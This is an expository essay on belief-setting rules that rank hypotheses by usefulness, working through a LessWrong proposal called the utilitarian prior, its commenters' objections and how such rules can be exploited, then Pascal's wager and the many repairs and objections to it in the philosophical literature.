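# Choosing beliefs by their usefulness, and how such a rule is exploited

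## A proposal to believe whatever is most useful

A belief-setting rule determines what an agent believes, or how strongly. The agent may be a person, a firm or a program. Most such rules are meant to produce true beliefs, so the agent believes what the evidence supports. Some philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied rules that rank hypotheses by usefulness instead. A hypothesis can rank high under such a rule because believing it benefits the agent, or because the agent could gain a great deal if it were true.

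These rules are appealing because people want their beliefs to help them. But anyone who can change the benefit an agent expects from a hypothesis can change what the agent believes without offering any evidence, and can then profit from that belief. An agent is exploitable in this sense when another party can design offers on which the agent predictably loses.

*Occam alternatives*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, briefly proposes usefulness as an alternative to Occam's razor for choosing beliefs. The discussion dates from about 2012, since one commenter mentions the public mourning after Kim Jong Il's death in December 2011 and another treats Barack Obama's re-election as an open question. The proposer claimed no special commitment to the idea and asked for critiques, which came quickly. Most of them require only a little probability theory.

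### Terms from probability and decision theory

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is exactly as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain.

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of fair coins and two-headed coins, and you draw one. Your prior, the credence you have before any evidence, is 0.5 that the coin has two heads. You toss it and it lands heads. The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable it makes the evidence, which is 1 for the two-headed coin and 0.5 for the fair one. Your posterior, the credence after the evidence, is then (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or two thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the general rule, called conditionalization, that the new credence in a statement S equals the old probability of S given the evidence E, or P(S and E) / P(E). The arithmetic is quicker with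 odds. Prior odds of 1 to 1, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, give posterior odds of 2 to 1.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *the bayesian mindset* gives the example of travel insurance that costs 10 dollars and would refund a 500 dollar fare. A traveller who sees a 1% chance of using it can expect an average refund of 5 dollars, so they should not buy it.

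The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts consequences. An apple tree that costs money today and bears fruit in five years is only a loss to an agent with a two-year horizon. Discounting reduces the weight of later consequences by a fixed factor per period. At a factor of 0.9 a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in two years counts as 81. A bounded utility function has a finite maximum and minimum. If the maximum is 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of any reward can add at most 0.001 to expected utility.

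Bounds matter because of Pascal's mugging, a demand backed by a promise or threat so large that even a tiny credence in it outweighs what the agent would lose by complying. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reports the general view that an agent who can be exploited this way is irrational and flawed.

### Occam's razor and its rivals

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Applying it requires a measure of simplicity, and the length of an English sentence is inadequate. The LessWrong essay *Occam's Razor* cites the novelist Robert Heinlein's retort that the simplest explanation is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. That sentence is short only because the word "witch" leaves so much complexity unstated.

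The Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis a weight proportional to $2^{-L}$, where L is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the hypothesis. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs 13 bits gets an eighth of the weight of one that needs 10. The number of possible programs doubles with each added bit, so the weights have to fall roughly that fast or their total would be infinite, and probabilities must add up to one. Even with the halving, the total is finite only if no valid program is the beginning of another, a condition that the formal definition imposes. A commenter on *Occam alternatives* concluded that any workable prior will end up correlating with complexity, whatever its designer bases it on.

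None of this proves that simple theories are more likely to be true. *Occam's Razor* (2016), a page of notes that shares its title with the essay above, acknowledges that nearly everyone prefers them but expresses doubt that the preference is justified. The proposer had come to a similar doubt while comparing reported apparitions of the Virgin Mary with UFO sightings. After meeting people who rejected the razor outright, the proposer looked for a justification beyond taste and found nothing very convincing. The post therefore lists several alternatives to the razor, most of them only half serious, and commenters examined them.

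| Prior | Weight of a hypothesis | Commenters' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Equal for all hypotheses that explain the data | There are infinitely many, and equal weights cannot add up to one |
| Skeptics' | Inversely proportional to the number of observations it claims to explain | "Heads" would come out twice as probable as "heads or tails" |
| Conservative | Higher the shorter the program that turns the accepted hypothesis into the new one | The rule needs a first hypothesis to start from |
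| Social | Higher the more often, the more recently and the more grandly people have proposed it | The proponents have nothing to guide their own guesses |
| Utilitarian | Proportional to the expected net utility of believing it | See below |

The utilitarian prior is the one the proposer liked, and its nickname is Pascal's Goldpan. In words, the most useful explanation is usually correct, all else being equal. In symbols, if V(H) is the usefulness of hypothesis H, then

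$$P(H_i) = \frac{V(H_i)}{V(H_1) + V(H_2) + \cdots}$$

(The post has "likelihood" on the left-hand side. A commenter asked whether "prior probability" was meant, and it plainly was.)

The argument for the rule is that a rational agent that wants to maximize its utility cares about truth only so far as truth helps. The proposer expected that human beings who followed the rule would settle on much the same theories as users of Occam's razor, because simple theories are easier for limited minds to handle. The proposer illustrated the rule with the television series *Stargate SG-1*, in which the scientist Samantha Carter explains why the team is doomed and prepares to die well, while her commander Jack O'Neill ignores her and tries whatever might get them out. The proposer preferred O'Neill's approach.

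Commenters noted that the scriptwriters make sure O'Neill is right. But his conduct makes sense even without an unusual prior. If the team has a 95% chance of being doomed whatever it does, and a 5% chance that one particular plan will save it, ordinary expected utility favours the plan. O'Neill can keep his credence in rescue at 0.05 and still work only on that plan. The proposer agreed, but added that the credences themselves would differ between the rules. They would, which is dangerous because O'Neill's credence also determines how much he would stake on rescue when he has something else to lose.

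### Two kinds of usefulness

The post uses "useful" for two quantities. The value of holding a belief is the utility an agent gets from having it, whether or not it is true. The value if true is the utility the agent could get by acting well if the belief were true. Suppose a lost hiker wonders whether there is a hut over the ridge. The value if true is a night under a roof. The value of holding the belief includes the courage it gives her even if there is no hut, minus the effort of walking there for nothing.

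The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* makes a closely related distinction between truth-dependent pragmatic arguments, which are based on benefits that come only if the belief is true, and truth-independent ones, based on benefits that come whether or not it is true.

The post's definition, "expected net utility of the agent believing it", describes the value of holding a belief. The proposer's worked example, later in the thread, instead uses the belief's value if true. Much of the disagreement between the proposer and the commenters comes from this slip, because the best-known objection to the rule defeats one version but doesn't apply to the other.

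### The man who flaps his arms

A commenter asked readers to imagine someone deciding whether to believe that he can fly by leaping off a cliff and flapping his arms. If the belief is correct he gains a great deal, since he can fly and is a scientific marvel. If it is false he dies horribly. Let p be the probability that he can fly. The expected utility of the belief, for a man who will act on it, is

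$$p \times \text{gain} + (1-p) \times \text{loss}$$

If the gain is 1,000 and the loss is 9,000, the belief is worth 900 when p is 0.99 and −8,990 when p is 0.001. It breaks even at p = 0.9. So he needs p to calculate how useful the belief is, but he was supposed to get p from its usefulness. The commenter concluded that people do best to keep the system that works out what is true mostly separate from the one that works out what to do.

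The proposer found this too vague and answered with an example. A paperclip-making AI receives a black-box machine and the specifications of two possible control schemes. It calculates that it can make 700 paperclips a second if scheme A is correct and 300 a second if scheme B is, so it sets its priors at 0.7 and 0.3. It then either acts on the weighted mixture or runs experiments until its posterior is good enough. The proposer saw no intractable circularity in this.

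The proposer is right about the value if true. The figure of 700 already assumes that scheme A is correct, so the AI can write it down without any credence in A. But the objection still applies to the value of holding, and the example doesn't answer it. To work out that value, the AI would have to estimate what it would lose by believing in A when B is correct, and weight that loss by the probability of B.

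The problem with this escape is that the value if true leaves out the loss that a false belief brings. In the cliff example, if an ordinary day on the ground is worth 1, the man compares 1,000, if he can fly, with 1, if he can't, and gives flight a prior of 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. At that credence, leaping has an expected utility of about +990. He will stay on the cliff only if the evidence favours "I cannot fly" by more than about 111 to 1.

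The priors also depend on where the agent puts zero on its utility scale, which is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every outcome changes the priors, although it changes no ordinary decision. If the paperclip AI has a second machine that makes 1,000 paperclips a second under either scheme, the totals become 1,700 and 1,300. The prior for scheme A then drops from 0.7 to about 0.57, though nothing about the black box has changed. If one of the totals is negative, the formula yields a negative probability.

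### What makes the experiments informative

The proposer's AI could correct a bad prior by experiment. Another commenter objected that without Occam's razor, experiments provide no information about the future. The proposer replied that plenty of people have never heard of the razor, or reject it, and still believe in the future. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that people who have never heard of Newtonian mechanics also believe that rocks fall, and that someone who rejects the theory still has to explain why they do.

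In a variant of the paperclip case, scheme A makes 700 paperclips a second for ever, while scheme A* makes 700 a second until tomorrow and 7,000 a second from then on. Any result the AI can observe today is equally likely under both, so the posterior odds between them will equal the prior odds, however many tests it runs. The Solomonoff prior favours A because A* takes longer to describe. If the change of rate takes 20 more bits to write down, A* starts with about a millionth of the weight of A. Under the utilitarian prior, A* starts with more weight than A because it would make more paperclips. Tomorrow's observations will refute A*, but A**, which puts the change of rate a day later, will not have lost any weight.

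The proposer also argued that truth and usefulness rarely diverge. An agent tests a model by its predictions and gains utility by acting on those same predictions, so once evidence dominates the posterior, the models more likely to be true are also more useful. That seems fair for a model of a machine that someone runs every day. It doesn't help with A and A*, because the evidence favours neither and the choice between them depends entirely on the prior.

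One commenter objected that the rule is circular for agents who value truth for its own sake, since they would hold both that it is good to believe true things and that things good to believe are more likely to be true. The proposer thought the same complaint applied to simplicity, because a critic could equally say that he values truth and not simplicity as such. The commenter replied that Occam's razor is arbitrary but not circular. This is the better argument, because you can count a program's bits without knowing whether the program is correct.

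### Beliefs that feed on themselves

An agent could accept the circle by starting with some credence, working out how useful each belief is, resetting the credence, and repeating. A commenter predicted that this would be unstable. Someone who thinks a stock market crash is likely will find it useful to believe in one, while someone who thinks it unlikely will find the opposite belief useful. Each will drift to an extreme, and the process does not favour the correct one.

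Whether that happens depends on the payoffs. Suppose that being right about the market is worth 10, whichever way it goes, and that being wrong is worth b. An investor with credence p in a crash values the belief in a crash at 10p + b(1 − p), and the belief in no crash at 10(1 − p) + bp. The two add up to 10 + b, so her next credence in a crash is

$$p' = \frac{b + (10-b)\,p}{10+b}$$

Suppose the investor starts with a credence of 0.6. If b is 2, she moves to about 0.57 and then drifts towards 0.5. If b is −5, she moves to 0.8 and then to 1.4, which isn't a probability. If b is 0, she stays at 0.6, as she would at any other starting credence. The commenter's fear is therefore justified when a false belief has negative utility. But the zero point of utility is arbitrary, so whether her credence is stable can depend on how she writes down the same preferences.

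The proposer replied by appealing to symmetry. Any theory that lets someone predict the market has high utility, whether it predicts a crash or a boom. An agent that holds only one belief at a time may switch abruptly between such theories, but the proposer had in mind an agent that keeps every hypothesis in a weighted mixture, where equal and opposite theories should cancel out. The proposer admitted to not having done the mathematics.

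The proposer meant the same reply to deal with sentences that say believing them will be rewarded. A commenter gave the example of a sentence saying that it is highly useful to believe both the sentence itself and that Santa Claus exists. Each such sentence has a counterpart that says it is just as useful to believe that Santa Claus does not exist, and the proposer expected the two to cancel out. The commenter answered that the original sentence still conflicts with the plain statement about Santa Claus.

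Symmetry requires the opposed hypotheses to be worth the same, and they seldom are. An investor who owns shares and has no way to bet on a fall can gain far more from a boom than from a crash, so the rule makes her optimistic about the market because of what she owns. Even if the two values cancelled exactly, the rule would give a crash and a boom even odds, however often crashes had happened in the past. Someone who wants to be believed can also always promise slightly more than is promised for believing the opposite.

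### Counting the reward twice

The proposer also tried to put the idea into a formula, starting from AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At step k, AIXI chooses its action by

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here the a's are actions, the o's are observations, the r's are rewards, and m is the agent's horizon, the last step it counts. The final sum runs over every program q that would produce this sequence of observations and rewards in response to these actions, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of q. AIXI therefore considers every possible environment, weights each by the Solomonoff prior, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

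In the proposer's version, the best reward that the agent could expect if q were the true environment takes the place of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. On writing this out the proposer saw that it wasn't circular but that it was "definitely double-counting", and was unsure whether that was a problem. (Some learning algorithms weight hypotheses by reward on purpose.)

The utilitarian prior makes a plain expected-utility maximizer count the payoff twice, once in the prior and once in the decision. In the paperclip machine example, assume that operating the machine by the wrong scheme produces nothing. With even priors and an experiment that favours B by 3 to 1, the posteriors are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Scheme A then has an expected output of 0.25 × 700 = 175 paperclips a second, and scheme B has 0.75 × 300 = 225, so the AI should choose B. With the utilitarian prior, the odds start at 7 to 3 for A, and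 the same evidence changes them to 7 to 9, which is 0.4375 for A and 0.5625 for B. The AI multiplies by the output again, gets about 306 for A and 169 for B, and runs scheme A. Judged by the even priors, this choice loses an expected 50 paperclips a second.

At the cliff, the effect grows with the prize. Raising the glory of flight from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would multiply the evidence needed to stop an agent with a fixed prior by a thousand, but would multiply the evidence needed to stop a follower of the utilitarian prior by a million. This makes the follower easier to exploit with promises of large rewards.

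### Time, wishes and forgetting

Several objections mainly concern the value of holding a belief. One commenter asked over what period the agent should count utility, and remarked that most pieces of knowledge either don't affect it or affect it in ways nobody could predict. Another offered the hypothesis "I will certainly become a millionaire tomorrow", which takes little effort to think of and is delightful to believe. The belief is worth having if the period is one evening, but a month would also include the disappointment and the debt for whatever the believer bought on credit. So the rule gives no answer until someone chooses a period, and that choice can reverse the answer. The commenter concluded that usefulness can reasonably direct future research but makes no sense as a way to set the priors of hypotheses already under consideration.

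*Against Occam's Razor*, another LessWrong post, proposes a modest rule of this kind, a "Lazy prior" that selects whichever competing model is easiest to work with, since a rough prediction today can be more useful than a good one in ten years. The agent can observe for itself how easy a model is to use, and a model can't rank higher just because it predicts a huge reward.

The proposal also faces a psychological obstacle. To work out how useful a belief in UFOs would be, a commenter argued, a person needs an accurate model of the world, and that model must already include the probability that UFOs exist. She can't then forget that probability, and she can't practice "doublethink", George Orwell's word for holding two contradictory beliefs at once, at will. This is a problem for anyone who tries to adopt a belief deliberately for its benefits, but less of a problem for a program that someone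 else has designed or for habits of mind that people never chose.

Commenters did find one setting where a false belief might be useful. In a society that punishes heretics, sharing the official faith looks safer. One commenter pointed out that neighbours punish conduct and cannot see beliefs, so pretending should be enough. After Kim Jong Il's death, for example, people had to display grief but didn't have to feel it. Another replied that humans are good at detecting lies and bad at telling them, so the safest way to seem to believe something is often to believe it. That may well be how some people come by their beliefs, but it gives no reason to think the beliefs are true, and a prior is supposed to measure how likely a belief is to be true.

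### Four omissions and their remedies

In response to the example of the man on the cliff, the proposer conceded that the rule can be disastrous with a poorly chosen utility function. The function may give too little weight to consistency with past evidence, cover only the short term, include only direct consequences, or leave out alternatives. The nickname was partly a warning that naive utility functions would leave the rule's followers "excessively susceptible to wagers, muggings, and so on". The proposed remedies reverse these four faults, and each requires more than it seems to.

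Giving enough weight to past evidence would keep the man off the cliff. But a large enough promised benefit will outweigh consistency with the evidence if consistency is only one good among others. If consistency outranks every other good, usefulness only breaks ties between theories that fit the evidence equally well, which leaves little of the original rule. One commenter sketched a utility function of this stricter kind. It gives a theory credit for each prediction according to how improbable the prediction was beforehand (the negative logarithm of its probability, so a one-in-eight prediction earns 3 bits), and selects the highest scorer among the theories whose predictions all pass testing. This looks reasonably safe, but the safety comes from the tests, and the scoring needs probabilities that usefulness does not provide.

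A longer horizon also solves the cliff problem, because an agent that looks only two seconds ahead counts the thrill of jumping but not the impact. But it gives the agent a reason to believe a sentence that another commenter wrote for the discussion, in which the speaker expects "nigh-unbounded utility" after death but cannot bring about that death. The agent gives up nothing by holding this belief, and no living person can test it. An agent with a short horizon would ignore it. Discounting at 0.9 a year shrinks a reward fifty years away to about half a per cent of its value, but the commenter can offset this by promising two hundred times as much. A ceiling on utility would stop the promises from growing, though the commenter could still promise the maximum.

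To count a belief's indirect consequences, an agent must predict what the belief will lead it to do and what will follow from that. These predictions require a causal model of the world, and the agent must have set its credences in that model by some rule other than usefulness.

The appeal to symmetry depends on considering every alternative, because a promise cancels only if its opposite is also on the list. The list is infinite, and the proposer asked whether infinitesimal weights could allow every hypothesis to start with equal weight when averaging usefulness. A commenter replied that the average would then depend on the order of the list. Suppose infinitely many hypotheses are worth 1 and infinitely many are worth 0. The average is one half if the two kinds alternate, but two thirds if two hypotheses worth 1 are listed for each one worth 0. The proposer accepted that this was much more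 damaging to a utilitarian prior than the worry about computing it, since there is little reason to expect usefulness to vary in any orderly way along a list of hypotheses.

The proposer still expected the four remedies to prevent the obvious failures, but acknowledged that there might be no utility function that would make the rule safe, and that this would be a compelling reason to abandon it.

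## Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal, one of the founders of probability theory, argued that people should believe in God because of how much they stand to gain. The argument appears in *Pensées*, a collection of his notes published in 1670, after his death. Pascal did not claim to have a proof that God exists. He compared the question to a coin toss at an infinite distance, which reason cannot settle. He held that everyone has to bet on it, since a person who lives without God has already bet that God does not exist.

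Half of the utilitarian prior's nickname comes from Pascal's wager, but Pascal does not let usefulness change anyone's credence. He asks which belief to pursue given the agent's existing credence, so he avoids the circularity in the example of the man on the cliff. He still recommends a belief for its benefits. His argument is also a test of two of the remedies that the proposer of the utilitarian prior suggested, a longer horizon and a full list of alternatives.

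### The table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* presents the argument as a decision table in which a, b and c are any finite utilities. Wagering for God means adopting a way of life that fosters belief in him and keeping to it until death.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | a |
| Wager against God | b | c |

If p is the agent's credence that God exists, the expected utilities are

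$$E(\text{for}) = p\times\infty + (1-p)\,a = \infty \qquad\quad E(\text{against}) = p\,b + (1-p)\,c$$

The first is infinite for any positive p, and the second is finite, so the agent should wager for God.

A finite reward, R, makes it easier to see why the size of p doesn't matter when the reward is infinite. Suppose that devotion reduces utility by 1 and that unbelief brings 0 whether or not God exists. Devotion is then the better bet when pR is greater than 1. At a credence of 0.001, R has to exceed 1,000, and at one in a million it has to exceed 1,000,000. For every positive credence, some finite reward is large enough, so an infinite reward is large enough for all of them.

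Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, uses this to show that the argument can do without infinity. Only finitely many people will ever live, so one of them has the smallest positive credence in God, and a reward big enough to win over that person will win over everyone else with a positive credence. (A stranger with a large finite promise relies on the same freedom to choose R in Pascal's mugging.)

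An agent whose credence in God is exactly zero escapes the wager, because zero times infinity counts as zero here. But conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero, so she would have to stay an atheist whatever evidence she saw. A less drastic option is an infinitesimal credence, which is positive but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Multiplying it by the infinite reward might give a finite value. Pascal seems to have noticed this, since he requires that there be only "a finite number of chances of loss".

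### Learning to believe

Pascal imagines a reader who accepts the reasoning but protests that he is "so made that I cannot believe". Pascal advises him to copy people who have overcome the same trouble. They began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said, and belief followed from habit. Pascal adds that this will "deaden your acuteness", or, in a blunter translation of the French, turn the reader into a beast. A reader who comes to believe this way therefore loses some of the ability to notice that the belief is mistaken.

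Shaffer (2017) argues in *A Thoroughly Modern Wager* that the traditional table does not describe a decision, because an option must be something the agent can do by choosing it, and nobody can believe in God by choosing to. In his account, the agent can instead choose acceptance, a commitment to act as if God exists, which she makes for practical reasons. The philosopher Ian Hacking had already read Pascal similarly, as offering a choice between indifference to God and conduct that will probably lead to belief. Hájek and Jackson allow both readings in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, distinguishing a wager on believing from a wager on acceptance.

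Shaffer's objection holds against a table whose rows are beliefs, but not against one whose rows are ways of life, though this change introduces a second probability. If God rewards only believers, and devotion leads to belief with probability r, then the chance of the reward is p × r. Someone who thinks that attending mass has a one in ten chance of converting her needs a finite reward ten times as large as if conversion were certain. A defender can answer that God would reward an honest effort, but William James suspected that God might refuse people who came to him for the reward, which would lower the chance further. If the reward is infinite, these reductions don't change the result as long as the chance stays above zero.

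Pascal closes with a different consideration, the value of holding the belief. He says the believer will be honest, humble, grateful and a sincere friend, and will gain "in this life". If Pascal is right, the believer loses nothing by being devout, and the argument doesn't need the infinite reward. Whether such benefits can justify a belief is a question about practical reasons in general, and it arises even without heaven.

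### Tossing a coin for salvation

The indifference to small chances turns out to be too much of a good thing. Hájek, building on remarks by the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, considers someone who tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\infty + \tfrac{1}{2}\times(\text{a finite number}) = \infty$$

Someone who lets chance decide whether she wagers for God has the same infinite expectation as someone who chooses devotion outright. Decision theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. She could wager for God only if a die lands on six, or only if her lottery ticket wins. Even having a beer has infinite expectation, since there is some chance that she will become devout later anyway. The same is true of every other action, so Pascal's premises give her no reason to choose devotion.

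This problem also affects people who doubt Pascal's table. If a doubter gives even a tiny positive credence to the table being correct, multiplying that credence by infinity still gives infinity, so all her options tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "Pascal's Revenge".

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends the wager by arguing that an agent whose coin lands tails is back where she started. If it was rational to toss the coin once, it is rational to toss it again, and with probability 1 it will eventually land heads. Robertson replies with a series of dice that have 4 sides, then 9, then 16, and so on. Someone who wagers for God only when one of these dice lands on 1 has only a 50% chance of ever doing so, even if she rolls forever. Easwaran and Monton answer that an idealized agent could finish the whole series in a moment and would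 then have to roll again. If she could roll at uncountably many points in time, she would be certain to end up wagering for God.

This seems to have little bearing on the people Pascal was addressing. A person with forty years to live who enters a million-to-one lottery every week will enter it 2,080 times, and has about a 0.2% chance of becoming devout that way. She can't count on repeating the gamble until she wins, but each entry still has infinite expected utility.

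The simpler response is to add a premise. George Schlesinger proposed that when expectations are infinite, an agent should choose the option most likely to win the prize. Most people would surely prefer a 0.9 chance of infinite bliss to a 0.1 chance, and this rule ranks outright devotion above letting a coin toss decide whether to believe. Hájek finds the rule plausible but points out that Pascal never states it, so it rescues a similar argument rather than Pascal's own.

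### Better infinities

Another repair is to replace ∞ with a reward that shrinks when the agent multiplies it by a probability. The mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers include a number ω that is greater than every ordinary number but follows the usual rules of arithmetic, so half of ω is less than ω, and ω + 1 is more. With a reward of ω, the coin toss is worth about half as much as outright devotion. Chen and Rubio (2020) prove in *Surreal Decisions* that an agent whose preferences satisfy close analogues of the standard axioms can be treated as maximizing expected utility in these numbers.

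Paul Bartha's relative utilities avoid putting a number on salvation in the first place. His basic quantity, which Hájek and Jackson quote, compares options A and B by how far each lies from a base point Z:

$$U(A,B;Z) = \frac{U(A)-U(Z)}{U(B)-U(Z)}$$

Let Z be an ordinary life, let B be salvation, and let A be a coin toss between the two. The ratio is then one half. The agent prefers A to B only if the ratio is greater than 1, so she prefers salvation to the toss. If A is instead an ordinary life with a good dinner added, the ratio is 0, because salvation is infinitely better than a dinner. Since the formula uses differences, the result doesn't depend on where she puts zero on her utility scale. That dependence was one of the problems with the utilitarian prior.

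Hájek thinks every such repair conflicts with something Pascal believed. Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing, and he regarded salvation as the best thing there could be. Using ∞ for the value of salvation fits both beliefs, but it makes all the gambles equally good. Using ω gives the gambles different values, but then ω + 1 would be better than salvation, and ω² would be infinitely better.

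The second horn seems easier to accept for anyone more interested in the practical argument than in Pascal's theology. Chen and Rubio doubt that it is rational to consider salvation plus an apple no better than salvation alone. But if there is no best possible reward, someone who invents a new god can always promise a larger infinite reward than the last inventor did.

### A god who punishes the wrong worshippers

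The table has only two columns, so it leaves out other religions. As the French philosopher Denis Diderot wrote in 1746, "An Imam could reason just as well this way". The problem is worse if a rival god punishes the first god's followers. Suppose that this rival leaves everyone else alone, that his punishment is as bad as the first god's reward is good, and that the agent's credence in him is q.

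With infinite stakes, the value of following the first god becomes p × ∞ − q × ∞. This is undefined however small q is, so she can't compare devotion with anything else. With ω in place of ∞, devotion is worth (p − q)ω minus what she gives up for it, so she should follow the first god if and only if she finds him more probable than the rival.

The result is much the same with finite stakes. Suppose the reward is worth 1,000,000, the punishment −1,000,000, the burden of devotion −1, and unbelief 0. At a credence of 0.001 in the first god, and with no rival, devotion is worth 999. A rival who punishes that devotion reduces its value to 99 at a credence of 0.0009, and to −101 at a credence of 0.0011. If the rival with a credence of 0.0009 also rewards everyone who doesn't worship the first god, unbelief is worth 900 and devotion still only 99. The agent then does better by not worshipping the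 first god, even though she still thinks that god is more likely to exist than the rival.

Chen and Rubio work through a case with three gods. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else. Athena rewards everybody. Apollo rewards atheists and damns the rest, including people who worship him. An ordinary life in a world without gods is worth 100.

| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
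|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow Athena or Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

Suppose the agent's credences are 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god. Following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10, so she should follow Zeus. If her credences are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, in the same order, following Zeus is worth 0.1ω + 50 and atheism is worth 0.3ω + 50, so she should be an atheist. Replacing ω with a million changes neither ranking. If she had used ∞ instead, every row would contain both ∞ and −∞, and no option would have a defined value.

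Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager still depends on evidence, because the right bet depends on how probable each god is. That is true as long as the rewards are the same size. When the infinities differ, credence matters much less. If Apollo's reward to atheists belongs to a higher order of infinity than anything Zeus can do, atheism wins even though the agent thinks Zeus is five times as likely as Apollo. Only an infinitesimal credence in Apollo can prevent this. An agent with ordinary positive credences will therefore side with whichever hypothesis carries the largest infinity, so someone can exploit the agent by making up a hypothesis and choosing a large enough infinity for it.

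### Choosing between the gods

It is easy to make up gods. James Cargile suggested one for every real number x, who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. Defenders of the wager reply that gods offering equal rewards need not be equally probable, and that the agent can break the tie by following the most probable one, which is Schlesinger's rule again. This helps only if she has some way of deciding which god that is.

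Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods because no tradition backs them. James Franklin argues that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka objects that those readers also knew of Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the paganism of Greece and Rome, and could easily have thought of more. Saka seems right, and Diderot's example of an imam drew on a familiar religion. Appealing to tradition rules out Cargile's gods but still leaves a choice among the established religions.

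William Lycan and Schlesinger appeal instead to Occam's razor, because the idea of an absolutely perfect being is simpler than the idea of a god with particular tastes, which leaves more to explain. A follower of the utilitarian prior can't use this reply, because her rule would break the tie in favour of the god who promises most. The reply also supports a perfect being more clearly than the God of any one church, since a perfect being might well reward honest doubters.

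Bartha offers a more elaborate defence, in which the agent deliberates in rounds. In each round she adjusts her credence in each god in proportion to how good a bet that god looked in the previous round, much as natural selection increases the share of successful types in a population. Bartha counts a set of credences as worth choosing only if this process would leave it unchanged, and some sets meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result "a kind of vindication" of Pascal.

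But Bartha's procedure resets credences by usefulness, so it shares the weakness that a commenter found in the utilitarian prior. Suppose two jealous gods offer their own followers equal rewards. In each round, the agent multiplies her credence in each god by the expected reward for following him, then rescales the credences to sum to one. If she starts at 0.6 and 0.4, she moves to about 0.69 and 0.31, then to 0.84 and 0.16, and approaches certainty in the first god. If she had started with the numbers reversed, she would have become just as sure of the second. Credences can therefore be stable under this procedure without being any closer to the truth.

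### Discounting eternity

A longer horizon keeps the man on the cliff from leaping, but it makes the wager more tempting. Suppose that heaven supplies one unit of bliss a year, starting in 40 years, and that devotion takes away 0.01 units a year until then. An agent with a 40-year horizon counts only the loss, which totals 0.4 units. If her credence in heaven is 0.001, she needs 400 years of it to offset that loss, so she accepts the wager once her horizon exceeds 440 years. If her horizon is unlimited, the bliss adds up to infinity and she accepts at any positive credence.

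Discounting seems to deal with this. At 0.95 a year, the whole of heaven is worth

$$\frac{0.95^{40}}{1-0.95} \approx 2.6$$

units today. At a credence of 0.001, that is an expected 0.0026. Forty years of devotion, discounted in the same way, cost about 0.17, so the agent declines. She would need a credence of nearly 0.07 before the wager paid.

This works only because heaven supplies the same modest amount of happiness every year. Pascal promises "an infinity of an infinitely happy life", and no discount factor makes an infinitely happy year finite. Even if each year's happiness is finite, the total is infinite again if happiness grows by 6% a year, because 0.95 × 1.06 is slightly more than 1. For discounting to protect her, the agent also needs a limit on how good a single year can be. If that limit is 1, nothing anyone promises her can be worth more than 20 units. Her utility function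 is then bounded, and much of her protection comes from that bound.

Hájek describes another way to make an endless reward finite, by taking its long-run average. On this measure, a bottomless cognac enjoyed at 2 units an hour is better than a bottomless coffee at 1 unit an hour, although both totals are infinite. Heaven is worth 1, and any mortal life followed by nothing is worth 0, however good or bad it was. The wager then succeeds at every positive credence, whatever the believer gives up on earth, even their life. So discounting and averaging lead to opposite conclusions about the same heaven, and an agent can't settle the matter just by requiring finite values.

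People often discount later benefits because they are less certain to arrive, but that reason doesn't apply to the heaven in question. A tree that should fruit in five years may die in three, so the agent should lower her credence that the fruit will come. She should make that adjustment separately for each benefit, according to the evidence. This heaven lasts forever if it exists at all, and the 0.001 already includes her doubts about whether it exists.

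Otherwise discounting is a preference for enjoying things sooner. Hájek notes that it is consistent to have no such preference. It also seems consistent to have one, and an agent who does can fairly say that heaven comes too late to interest her much. But that is a matter of taste, and it gives someone who doesn't share the taste no reason to discount heaven. The same taste affects the rest of her life. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a woman of 40 gives a comfortable year at 80 about an eighth of the weight of a comfortable year now, and will save little for her old age. If she adopted the rate only to escape Pascal's argument, this is a strange consequence to accept. Her discounting looks like short-sightedness that happens to give a convenient answer in one case.

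Discounting also doesn't defeat Pascal's argument for good. Hájek reads Pascal as holding that a late convert who keeps the faith until death still gets the full reward. When the agent has one year left, heaven is worth 19 units to her, or an expected 0.019 at a credence of 0.001, and a year of devotion loses her 0.01. She now accepts the wager that she turned down 39 years earlier, at the same credence and the same discount rate. She could even have planned this at 40, apart from the risk of dying suddenly. To refuse in that last year as well, she would need a credence in heaven below about 0.0005, and discounting doesn't lower her credence.

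## Beliefs held for their side effects

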